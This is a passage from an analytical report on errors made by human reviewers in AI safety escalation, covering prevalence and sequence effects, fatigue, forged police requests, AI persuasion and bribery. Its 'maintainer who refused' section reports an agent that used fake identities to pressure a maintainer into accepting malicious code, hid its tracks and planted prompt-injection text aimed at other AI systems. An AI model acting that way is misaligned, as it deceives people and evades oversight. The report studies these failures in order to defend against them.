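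Rarity can also make people say "yes" more often, the opposite of the effect described so far. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, they gradually reduced the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants whose share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments.

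The effect also appeared in judgments closer to a reviewer's work. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last of the seven studies, participants played members of an ethics board and decided on 240 proposals for scientific research. When the researchers reduced the share of unethical proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. By analogy, a reviewer who rarely sees explicit plans for violence might start to refer people who write fiction that is only unpleasant, while believing that her standard has not changed.

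Levari and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this with the dots. They told some participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the effect still appeared. They told others to answer consistently, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. The bonus seems to have weakened the effect but did not remove it. The samples were small groups of Harvard students, with 21 to 91 in each of the first six studies, and whether a dot is blue has no objectively correct answer. But the result held across quite different materials, and it suggests that reminding reviewers to be consistent won't help much.

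The effect also works in reverse. When blue dots became more common, the students called fewer ambiguous dots blue. OpenAI's new image classifier nearly doubled the share of abusive images among the images its reviewers examine. If the reviewers respond as the students did, they will become more lenient with borderline images, even though the guideline hasn't changed. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

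Whether rarity makes people say "yes" less or more often can depend on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) gave the same people the dot task with and without feedback. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% partway through. With feedback after every answer, people called fewer dots blue as blue became rare, as in Wolfe's experiments. Without it, they called more dots blue, as in Levari's.

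Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, a person knows only that she is saying "yes" less often than before. If she suspects she has become too strict about what counts as blue, she will loosen her standard. With feedback, she also sees her mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so she becomes more cautious about saying "yes".

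Appeals can reveal reviewers' false alarms but not their misses. A reviewer who hears about reversed bans has a reason to become more cautious about banning, while one who doesn't may start to count more things as threats. The company could therefore change what its reviewers count as a threat by changing whether it tells them about appeals.

This explanation is incomplete, since people may miss a target without making any judgment about it. In Becker's eye-tracking experiment, people missed some targets because they never looked at them and others because they looked but didn't recognise them. If a reviewer overlooks the important sentence in a long chat and, on the same day, is too severe about a sentence she did read, her total number of referrals might not change.

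The usual remedy for a widening concept is recalibration, in which reviewers decide a set of old cases with settled answers and compare results. This gives them feedback they otherwise lack, and feedback made people's definitions more alike in the dot task. But the set needs plenty of harmful cases, or reviewers may learn mainly to avoid false alarms. Keeping a few reference examples beside the screen is probably not enough, because Lyu and colleagues found that showing people examples did not change how their threshold moved. None of these experiments tested a recalibration meeting, so we don't know how well one would work for trained staff.

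### The previous case

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to alternate their decisions more than the cases justify. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after several heads a coin is due to land tails. Similarly, a judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next applicant to have a weaker claim.

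Such a judge reasons as if she were drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, five marked "grant" and five "deny". After she draws a "grant", only four of the remaining nine are marked "grant", so she starts the next case expecting a 44% chance of a good claim, not 50%. Strong evidence will overcome that expectation, but the expectation can decide a close case.

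The size of the effect varied by setting. (These figures come from the 2014 draft by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, who marked its results as subject to change.)

| Setting | Effect of the previous decision |
|---|---|
| US asylum judges | Up to 2% of decisions reversed |
| Indian loan officers in an experiment | Up to 9% reversed, among moderate officers with no reward for accuracy |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after a strike |

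For umpires, the effect doubled on pitches near the edge of the strike zone and after two identical calls in a row. The loan officers provide the clearest evidence because the experimenters shuffled the files and the decisions affected no real loans, so the officers had no quota to fill or applicant to be kind to.

A rival explanation is contrast, meaning that reviewers judge each chat against the one before it. A user who fantasises about hitting his boss looks mild after one who has listed the exits of a school, even to a reviewer with no beliefs about streaks. Chen and colleagues reported evidence against contrast as the main cause in their 2014 draft, but wrote in the 2016 version that they could not completely rule it out. The difference hardly matters to the user, because his treatment depends on another person's chat under either explanation.

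How many cases this would affect depends on how often reviewers say "yes". Chen and colleagues estimate the share of reversed decisions as

2 × d × a × (1 − a)

where a is the usual share of "yes" decisions and d is the drop in the chance of a "yes" after a previous "yes". For a judge who grants half of all claims, a drop of 4 percentage points reverses 2% of decisions. Reviewer A refers only 5% of accounts. Even the same 4-point drop, which would almost rule out two referrals in a row, would reverse fewer than four decisions in 1,000. The effect is likely to matter more at the top of an escalation path, where senior staff receive the doubtful cases and may refer a large share of them.

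Sequence effects appeared even when cases came in random order, so shuffling the queue only randomizes which users they affect. A second reviewer who sees the cases in a different order is more useful, because the two will usually have different preceding cases. With rare targets, by contrast, the second reader tends to share the first one's mistakes. Loan officers with more experience or stronger rewards for accuracy alternated less, as did those who took longer over a file. So a company that pushes reviewers to work faster may increase the influence of the previous case.

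### Does making decisions tire people out?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up mental effort, which makes later decisions worse. The most famous evidence comes from a 2011 study of 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. If hunger or tiredness caused this pattern, reviewers should not be given difficult cases just before lunch.

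Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon challenged the finding that judges rule favourably less often just before a break. They pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce a good part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end sessions with more refusals, even if she is not tired.

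Evidence from other professions is extensive but not very consistent. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from health care. One of the 23 analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts and linked heavier daily workloads to lower accuracy. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

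However, the theory's predictions are suspiciously flexible. Tired judges supposedly refuse parole because refusing is the easy option. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, expected tired doctors to prescribe more of certain drugs because prescribing them is easier. For a chat reviewer, the easy option could be to dismiss the case, which saves paperwork, or to escalate it, which leaves the decision to someone else. Almost any change over a shift would then count as evidence of fatigue, unless the researchers had committed to a prediction beforehand.

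Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied specialist nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. After exploring 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses as pilot data, they registered two predictions for the main study: tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often, and they would give higher urgency ratings on average.

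The method avoids the main weakness of the parole study. Calls reach whichever nurse is free, so nobody assigns the easy ones to tired staff. When the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, nurses who have worked for hours take calls alongside nurses who have just started. Andersson and colleagues compared these two groups, as well as decisions before and after breaks. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

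This is better evidence than the parole study, though Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a weaker effect or one limited to certain kinds of work. They also measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse could confuse two patients' symptoms without changing her average rating. A nurse is also on the phone with a worried person who will notice if she stops listening, while a reviewer reading a log has nobody to keep her attentive.

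That difference may help explain why the Swedish nurses showed no measurable change while the detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell by more than two-thirds. The nurses' work was hard and repetitive, but they had to judge the urgency of every call. The testers approved one harmless prompt after another. Expecting nothing to be wrong may impair reviewers more than effort or repetition does, although two studies of such different tasks can't establish that.

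This evidence gives a company little reason to expect that more breaks will make its reviewers noticeably more accurate, though breaks may still be worthwhile because they make the job more bearable. A company can test for fatigue in its own department fairly easily. If it assigns cases to reviewers at random and staggers their shifts, it can repeat the Swedish comparison using the times and decisions it already records.

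### Disturbing material

Unlike most parole judges and umpires, content moderators look at violence and abuse for hours every day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The harm to moderators is reason enough to limit their exposure, whether or not it also makes their decisions worse.

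Direct measurements seem scarce. None of the experiments described above tested professional content moderators, and the review of 23 articles on decision fatigue does not list content moderation among its fields. Moderators' accounts and health surveys can establish that they suffer, but to learn how this affects accuracy, researchers would need to know which decisions were wrong and how much disturbing material the reviewer had seen before each one. Companies hold the exposure records but rarely share them with outsiders.

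Strain could lead reviewers to refer too few cases or too many. A reviewer who dreads what she may find could close a file too early and miss the worst part of it. One who has grown numb could treat a credible threat as routine. Another, who has seen what happens when a warning is ignored, could start to see danger in harmless cases. These are plausible guesses. If all three happen in the same department, the average number of referrals may stay the same while individual decisions become much less reliable.

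Rotating reviewers between types of material is an obvious remedy for exposure, but it could make them less accurate. Someone who moves from child-abuse images, where software has already found many true cases, to violent chats, where most users are harmless, may keep using a threshold that doesn't suit the new material. In the dot experiment, people who had just finished a round with feedback and few blue dots stayed cautious when the next round began. Frequent moves also give reviewers less time to gain experience with any one kind of case, and experience was one of the factors that reduced sequence effects.

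Seeded cases create a similar conflict, because a realistic fake threat is still unpleasant to read. Adding 770 seeded cases to every 1,000 real ones to keep reviewers alert would expose them to much more violence. A smaller number, spread across several kinds of harm, seems a more reasonable compromise. To test whether rotation helps, a company could rotate a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and give both halves the same few seeded cases.

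## How reviewers can be deceived, persuaded or bribed

Tired reviewers make mistakes by accident, but other people also cause some mistakes on purpose. A user may want a reviewer to dismiss his case, and a stranger may want her to send the police to somebody else's home. Either could deceive her about the case, argue with her until she gives in, or bribe her.

The best-documented examples of deception and bribery come from outside AI safeguards, in the technology company departments that answer police requests and the customer support desk of a cryptocurrency exchange. They are a fair comparison because the staff involved, like reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic, had access to private information, discretion over what happened next, or both. The attackers did not need to break into the companies' systems because employees gave them what they wanted.

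### Forged emergencies

Police who want a user's data normally need a warrant or a subpoena. When someone's life is in danger, they can instead send an emergency data request, which needs no court order, and the company decides whether to comply. Meta's published test for complying was a good-faith belief in an "imminent risk of serious physical injury or death". This is close to OpenAI's test for referrals, so staff at the two companies make similar judgments.

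In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who had forged law enforcement requests, according to *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. The hackers are thought to have used hacked police email accounts, and some of the documents carried forged signatures. Discord, a messaging platform, also complied with a forged request. Its staff had verified that the message came from a genuine police account but did not know that a criminal was using it. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Google and Twitter were also deceived, and criminals used the data to extort women and minors.

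Apple provided data in response to 93% of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta provided some data for 77% of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. Most of these requests were presumably genuine, so the percentages are not error rates. But a forger whose request looked like the others could expect to succeed most of the time. Staff who rarely see a forgery may also stop looking for one, as airport screeners do with rare weapons.

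Refusing all such requests would be a bad solution, because the discretion that the forgers exploited also lets staff help in real emergencies. Allison Nixon, a security researcher, told Bloomberg that there was "a person trying to do the right thing" behind every failure. She added that trust-and-safety teams had often saved lives because they were free to respond quickly.

The problem continued after the 2022 reports. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies, warned that criminals were increasingly advertising hacked government email accounts for sending these requests. Some forged requests claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once. The FBI noted that criminals use urgency to cut short the analysis a request needs. PayPal refused one forged request even though it included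 a case number and a legal code.

Other companies have done less well. Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, summarises a *Wired* investigation, which reported that the internet provider Charter gave a man's name and home address to an impostor within minutes. A member of the group responsible claimed as many as 500 such requests, though he sells the service and so has reason to exaggerate. Some impostors are not even convincing. The digital rights group EFF describes one who left out a required form, named an officer who did not exist and wrote from an email account that anyone can open.

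In chat review, the suspect writes most of the evidence himself. The man with the parking question supplied both the worrying details and the novel that he said explained them. If he is lying about the novel, the reviewer may have nothing outside the chat to check his claim against, and reading the chat more carefully won't necessarily help.

Deception can also produce a false alarm. Someone could type threats from another person's account to try to have the police sent to that person, as hoax callers already do by telephone. WRVO's *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that a caller with an AI-generated voice made a bomb threat against a Californian high school in August 2026. Police responded and the school cancelled classes, but there was no bomb. In a survey with 766 responses from emergency communications staff, about 14% said that callers had targeted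 them with AI tools. The true share could be higher or lower, because a dispatcher may not recognise a good imitation and may mistake a strange voice for a fake one. Reviewers are in much the same position as dispatchers, because people could die if either ignores a genuine warning.

### Persuasion

A person who cannot fake the facts can still argue about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI models persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much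 further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Those 43 still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. The share who switched sides may be more relevant to a reviewer than the average shift, because she has to choose a side.

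The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

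In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and a model increased it by about 21 pence, both compared with the unpolitical chat. The model could therefore change what people did with their money as well as what they said they believed, although the sums were tiny.

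Case review only partly resembles these experiments. A reviewer normally reads a log rather than talking to the user. She has a guideline to apply and colleagues to consult, and her job is to be suspicious, whereas the participants had little reason to resist. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat has also made a mistake, while a participant who changed his mind about a policy had not necessarily made one, because a policy position has no correct rating.

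Appeals are the closest match, because a banned user writes to change a reviewer's mind and can have a model write the text. Anthropic receives far too many appeals for anyone to check 37 claims in each. An appeal form gives the writer fewer chances to answer objections than a live conversation does, so the effect may well be smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a reviewer would have decided the appeal long before then.

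A reviewer's own managers may also pressure or overrule her, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege OpenAI's leaders did.

### The maintainer who refused

An AI agent has already tried to pressure a real person into approving harmful code. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

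The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

The human check worked in this case. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge, so this isn't just one publicised refusal among approvals that went unnoticed. But most of the misbehaviour came from a single line of activity by one agent, and one maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of what another would do. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its investigation began with an automated alert about network traffic, not a report from the maintainer.

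The maintainer had some advantages over a chat reviewer. A maintainer can read code line by line and run it in isolation to see what it does, and usually loses little by wrongly rejecting a change. A reviewer can't test a user's intentions this way, and she has no safe default, since wrongly trusting a user and wrongly suspecting one can both do serious harm.

### The agents who took the money

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) disclosed that criminals had bribed a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer data. The company said the breach affected less than 1% of its monthly transacting users, which Fortune (2025) calculated as fewer than 80,000 people. The criminals demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Coinbase expected the breach to cost between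 $180 million and $400 million.

The agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to White, who writes a newsletter on the industry. Even the low estimate of the damage is therefore at least 36,000 times one agent's annual pay. Better pay would presumably make bribes less tempting, but no realistic salary could close a gap that large.

Coinbase's chief executive said in a video, transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller, that the attackers had been "looking for a weak link". They needed only a few agents to say yes. If a share f of staff would accept a bribe, and an attacker can approach all n people with access, the chance that at least one accepts is

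1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The values of f below are invented.

| Staff with access | If 1% would accept | If 0.1% would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

In a workforce of 500, an attacker has a good chance of finding someone who will take a bribe, even if each person is very likely to be honest. The employer may also catch the culprits too late. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had detected improper access by support staff in earlier months and dismissed those involved, but the criminals still had enough data to demand a ransom.

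A bribed reviewer at an AI company could copy private chats in the same way, or dismiss a flagged account. No case of either seems to be public. The dismissal would probably be harder to detect, because copying leaves unusual traces in an access log while a dismissal looks like ordinary work. Honest reviewers such as A and B already disagree often enough that one more odd decision would be hard to notice.

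### Attacking a person and attacking a classifier

Once someone finds a wording that a classifier fails to flag, he and anyone he shares it with can keep using it until the company notices and changes something. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The agent in AISI's test also tried this, planting instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. A model that reviews flagged chats, as Microsoft's does, has to read text that the suspect wrote, which could contain such instructions.

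A deceived reviewer can still notice something odd, ask a question and warn her colleagues. How much this helps depends on how often it happens. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and raises the alarm with probability w, and the company blocks the method after the first alarm. The attacker can then expect s/w successes by the first alarm. If 20% of attempts succeed, he can expect fewer than one success when 30% of attempts raise the alarm, and 20 when only 1% do.

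The forged police requests look more like the second case. That campaign had begun by January 2021 and reached many companies, and the FBI was still warning about the method almost four years later. Staff at one company could warn each other, but the forgers could send much the same document to another. So people are also vulnerable to a trick that criminals repeat at scale, at least when it looks like routine business and the victims work for different employers.

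Classifiers are easier to repair than reviewers. A company can retrain a classifier or add a rule, and the correction applies to every later case, although it may cause new false alarms. A company can also train a reviewer, but she may forget, and each new colleague has to learn the same lesson. An attacker can also choose a particular reviewer and find out about her debts or grudges. A classifier cannot be bribed, although an attacker could bribe the engineer who sets its thresholds.

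In an escalation path, an attacker's chances also depend on which error he wants. He can hide a real threat by fooling either the classifier or the reviewer, but he has to fool both to have an innocent person referred. Suppose, hypothetically, that for either kind of error he fools the classifier 10% of the time and the reviewer 20% of the time, and that the two failures are independent. He would then succeed in hiding a threat 28% of the time and in having an innocent person referred 2% of the time.

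| Attacker's aim | Classifier acts alone | Classifier, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real threat | 10% succeed | 28% succeed |
| Get an innocent person referred | 10% succeed | 2% succeed |

A reviewer who can only dismiss or confirm flags protects innocent people but gives guilty ones a second chance to escape. Companies may still prefer this arrangement, since a classifier that called the police by itself would also make many mistakes.

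### Which defences help

The most useful defence against forged requests is to verify them through a separate channel. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly came from. Discord's experience shows why contacting the sender is not enough, since a criminal who controls a police mailbox can answer any question sent to it. Staff need to call a number they found themselves. An Amazon employee called to confirm one request, according to Jacobs, and Amazon says it blocked the impersonator.

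Such calls take time that a real emergency may not allow, and the United States alone has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. KrebsOnSecurity's *Fighting Fake EDRs With ‘Credit Ratings’ for Police* (2022) reported that many security experts called the problem "fundamentally unfixable", although a former FBI agent had founded a company to rate how trustworthy each requester was. Reviewers often have no separate channel for checking the contents of a chat. They can't ring the man's sister to ask whether he writes crime novels, though the police can.

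Requiring two people to make a decision should work well against bribery. If 1% of reviewers are corrupt and software picks two at random, both will be corrupt in only about one case in 10,000. The rule is much weaker against a forged document, because both people see the same forgery. And if only referrals need two signatures, a bribed reviewer can still dismiss a case alone. Reviewers like A dismiss almost every case, so requiring a second signature on every dismissal would nearly double the work. A company could instead require a second signature only for the accounts with the highest risk scores and for a random sample of the rest. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of this works in a trust-and-safety department.

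Limiting access reduces the risk that one person will copy data without anybody's approval, which a second signature does not prevent. The FBI recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. In the table of bribes above, cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 10 helps more than making each of them ten times as honest. Crouse reports in *‘Expect Imposters' Coinbase Tells Customers Whose Information Was Exposed in Data Breach* that Coinbase announced different measures, including a new support hub in the United States and more spending on detecting insider threats.

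A reviewer who can read only the flagged message is easier to mislead than one who can read several weeks of conversation, so strictly limiting reviewers' access to prevent bribery could make deception easier. A reasonable compromise is to give the assigned reviewer access to the whole file only until she has decided.

Hiding the requester's identity from the reviewer helps when status or sympathy might sway her. It would also have hidden the fake supporters from the maintainer and left only the code, though it might also have hidden clues that the accounts were suspicious. With a police request, the main question is who sent it, so one employee could verify the sender while another judged the emergency without seeing the name.

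Hiding who wrote an appeal does little against a good argument. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model, and the models persuaded them anyway. A word limit on appeals might do more, since the models lost their lead when the researchers restricted both the length and speed of their replies. But it is unclear which restriction mattered, and the restricted models were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

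Companies can also hide the reviewer's identity from outsiders, which makes it harder for them to research her or offer her money, though her managers will still know who she is.

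## Testing a reviewer and testing a classifier

A company must test its reviewers to learn how often they are fooled, tired or wrong, and it must test its classifiers for the same reason. A decision step is auditable if someone other than the decider can check what the decision was, what standard it followed, and how often such decisions are wrong. In practice, this check consists of six operations.

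| Operation | On a classifier | On reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the standard | Read the policy text or the training labels | Read the enforcement guideline |
| Replay an old case | Run it again | Show it again months later, without saying so |
| Change one detail | Run both versions | Show each version to different people |
| Estimate misses and false alarms | Run a test set with known answers | Seed test cases, or have a second person decide blind |
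| Detect change over time | Rerun the same test set | Chart decisions week by week |
| Fix a fault and confirm the fix | Edit or retrain, then rerun everything | Train, then test on new cases |

### Reading the standard

An auditor can read the guideline that human reviewers enforce, if the company shares it, but won't learn from it how each reviewer decides borderline cases. Reading a classifier doesn't show how it will decide either, so an auditor has to run it, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019).

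A language model that applies a written policy seems easier to inspect, since anyone can read the policy, but the rest of its instructions also affect its decisions. In an experiment described by the University of Queensland (2026), researchers gave language models political personas and tested 400 of the more extreme personas on identifying hateful content. The personas changed the models' precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags) in line with the personas' politics, but did not change overall accuracy. An auditor who read only the policy, or measured only accuracy, would have missed these changes.

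### Replaying an old case

Replaying a case on a classifier is quick and cheap. When Wang and colleagues had models label 1,000 election posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash took about a minute and cost five cents. They estimated that one crowd worker would need nearly eight hours and cost $130.

A reviewer may also remember an old case, and repeat her decision just to be consistent or change it because she has heard how the case turned out. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to avoid this. The researchers gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that he or she had compared about seven months earlier, without mentioning that the pairs were old. The examiners repeated 89% of their match decisions and 90% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

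Examiners were less consistent on the pairs they rated as difficult, so a company could ask reviewers to rate each case's difficulty and send the difficult ones to a second person. Davidson suggests that the length of a model's reasoning could be a similar signal, because models wrote longer reasoning for the kinds of comparison that took people longer.

Retesting reviewers on chats they have already judged would probably be harder than retesting fingerprint examiners on old prints. Smudged prints look much alike, but a reviewer may well remember a man who asked where somebody parks and said it was for his crime novel. If OpenAI has kept the classifier that flagged the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, it can rerun it on the same messages, but it can't repeat the staff discussion because everyone who took part now knows what happened next.

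### Noise audits

A company can also show the same case to many reviewers, instead of showing it to one reviewer twice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit. The reviewers judge the same realistic cases separately, and the company measures how much their judgments differ, which it can do without knowing the right answers.

The best-known example comes from the insurance company whose underwriters differed so much. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman explained that the company constructed routine cases of the kind its specialists handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About 50 people read a case and put a dollar value on it. For any two of them, the audit took the difference between their premiums as a share of the average:

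difference = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership, one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average, and 55% was also the median difference among the insurer's underwriters. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Kahneman told Contagious that the insurer's executives had expected about 10%. When he and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgments vary, the median answer was also 10%.

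Kahneman argued that an insurer's quotes that are too low and too high don't cancel out. They are two mistakes, since the low quote may lose money and the high one may lose the customer. Similarly, mistaken referrals don't cancel out missed threats.

Referral is a yes-or-no decision, so the calculation is a little different. If a share q of reviewers would refer a given user, two reviewers picked at random disagree with probability

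2 × q × (1 − q)

If 30% of reviewers would refer him, two reviewers chosen at random will disagree 42% of the time. A company could run the audit by giving, say, 40 old cases to every reviewer in the department, to see which cases divide them and which reviewers are unusually strict. But the audit could not detect a mistake that they all make. Participants also usually know that an audit is an exercise, so they may take more care, and agree more, than on a busy shift.

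### Changing one detail

To find out what a decision in the parking case depended on, an auditor could delete the sentence about the crime novel, or give the user an Arabic name, and see whether the decision changes. With a classifier, she can run both versions. A reviewer who has read about the novel can't forget it, so the auditor has to show the two versions to different people, who may disagree for unrelated reasons. If 40% of reviewers would refer the user in one version and 50% in the other, she needs about 385 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few departments have that many reviewers.

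She can avoid this problem by varying many details across many cases. Davidson's experiment drew its pairs from 210,000 invented posts that varied in the slur used, the topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. It collected 27,810 decisions from people, which is enough to estimate how much each detail matters on average, but not to explain why one participant made one choice.

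The same posts can also be used to test models. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, found that the larger models' judgments were close to people's. But demographic biases remained, especially in smaller models, and some models were particularly sensitive to visual cues about a person's identity.

Varying one detail has revealed other faults that would be hard to find by reading. In the test of seven moderation systems on 1.3 million sentences, several language models applied different thresholds for hate speech depending on the group mentioned, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*. Rozado (2026) asked language models to choose between candidates and found that, when the outcome was favourable, most tended to prefer whichever candidate the prompt listed first. A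 small difference between ethnic groups disappeared when he removed the field that stated ethnicity. So an auditor of classifiers can find a cause, remove it and check the result within a day.

### The argument from discrimination law

Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein built on this kind of test to argue more broadly that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. When an employer hires fewer women than men, a court has to find out why. The manager may lie about his reasons, or he may not know them, because people often invent explanations for their choices afterwards.

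An algorithm for screening job applicants consists of two programs. The trainer learns from past data how to predict some outcome, such as a salesperson's revenue, and produces the screener, which scores each applicant. An investigator can change an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. She can also check which outcome the trainer was predicting and which data it used. If women score lower because the training data contain biased evaluations, she can trace the gap to those data, whereas she might have no comparable way to trace a hiring manager's decision.

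The argument holds only if a company stores every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and makes them available for examination and experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

They go a little too far when they write that experimenting with behaviour is impossible with humans, since Davidson's experiment did that with groups of people. But they are right about individual decisions. If a user suspects that a reviewer reported her because of her name, no experiment can show what that reviewer would have done with the same chat under another name.

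The argument also fits some safeguards better than others. A hiring algorithm can learn from thousands of employees whose sales are on record. Very few chatbot users go on to attack anyone, so a classifier for violent threats has to learn mostly from people's opinions about which chats look dangerous. An investigator with full access could discover that those opinions were biased but would have few real outcomes to compare them with. A company that rents a general-purpose language model may not have the training data it would have to disclose.

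Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that when a person can override an algorithm, the records show exactly where that happened. In an escalation path, every flag that a reviewer dismisses is such an override, so an auditor can pull all the dismissals and look for patterns, such as one reviewer who repeatedly dismisses flags on threats against former partners.

### Counting misses and false alarms

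To measure an error rate, an auditor needs cases whose correct answers are known. She can run a classifier on a test set of these cases, or add them to the queue to test human reviewers. Anthropic in effect did the latter when it inserted one dangerous command into each tester's coding session.

Good seeded cases take a lot of work to make. A fake account needs a believable history, or reviewers will spot it and take more care with it than with real ones. If reviewers swap notes, a case becomes useless once one of them recognises it. A reasoning model might notice the same clues, but the auditor can test it on exact copies of real traffic. That is harder with human reviewers, who may remember the originals. The company must also intercept the reviewer's decision before anyone acts on it, or the fake case could be reported to the police.

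Blind second review tests reviewers without fake cases. Another reviewer decides a sample of real cases without seeing the first decision, and a senior colleague settles the disagreements. This is hard to game because the first reviewer doesn't know which cases are in the sample. But it reveals only the mistakes that one reviewer makes and the other doesn't.

The second reviewer has to be blind because people tend to accept an answer already in front of them. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared professional reviewers and six models on 1,500 social media videos, judging whether each showed drugs, violence or children's content that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers reached an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974. The best models reached 0.91, and one of them cost $28.

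The reviewers had an advantage, however. Their score came from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their labels, while the models had to match labels from those same reviewers. Any doubtful label the senior colleague accepted would have raised the reviewers' score and could have lowered the models'. Levi and colleagues also work for Zefr, which sells this kind of review to advertisers. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

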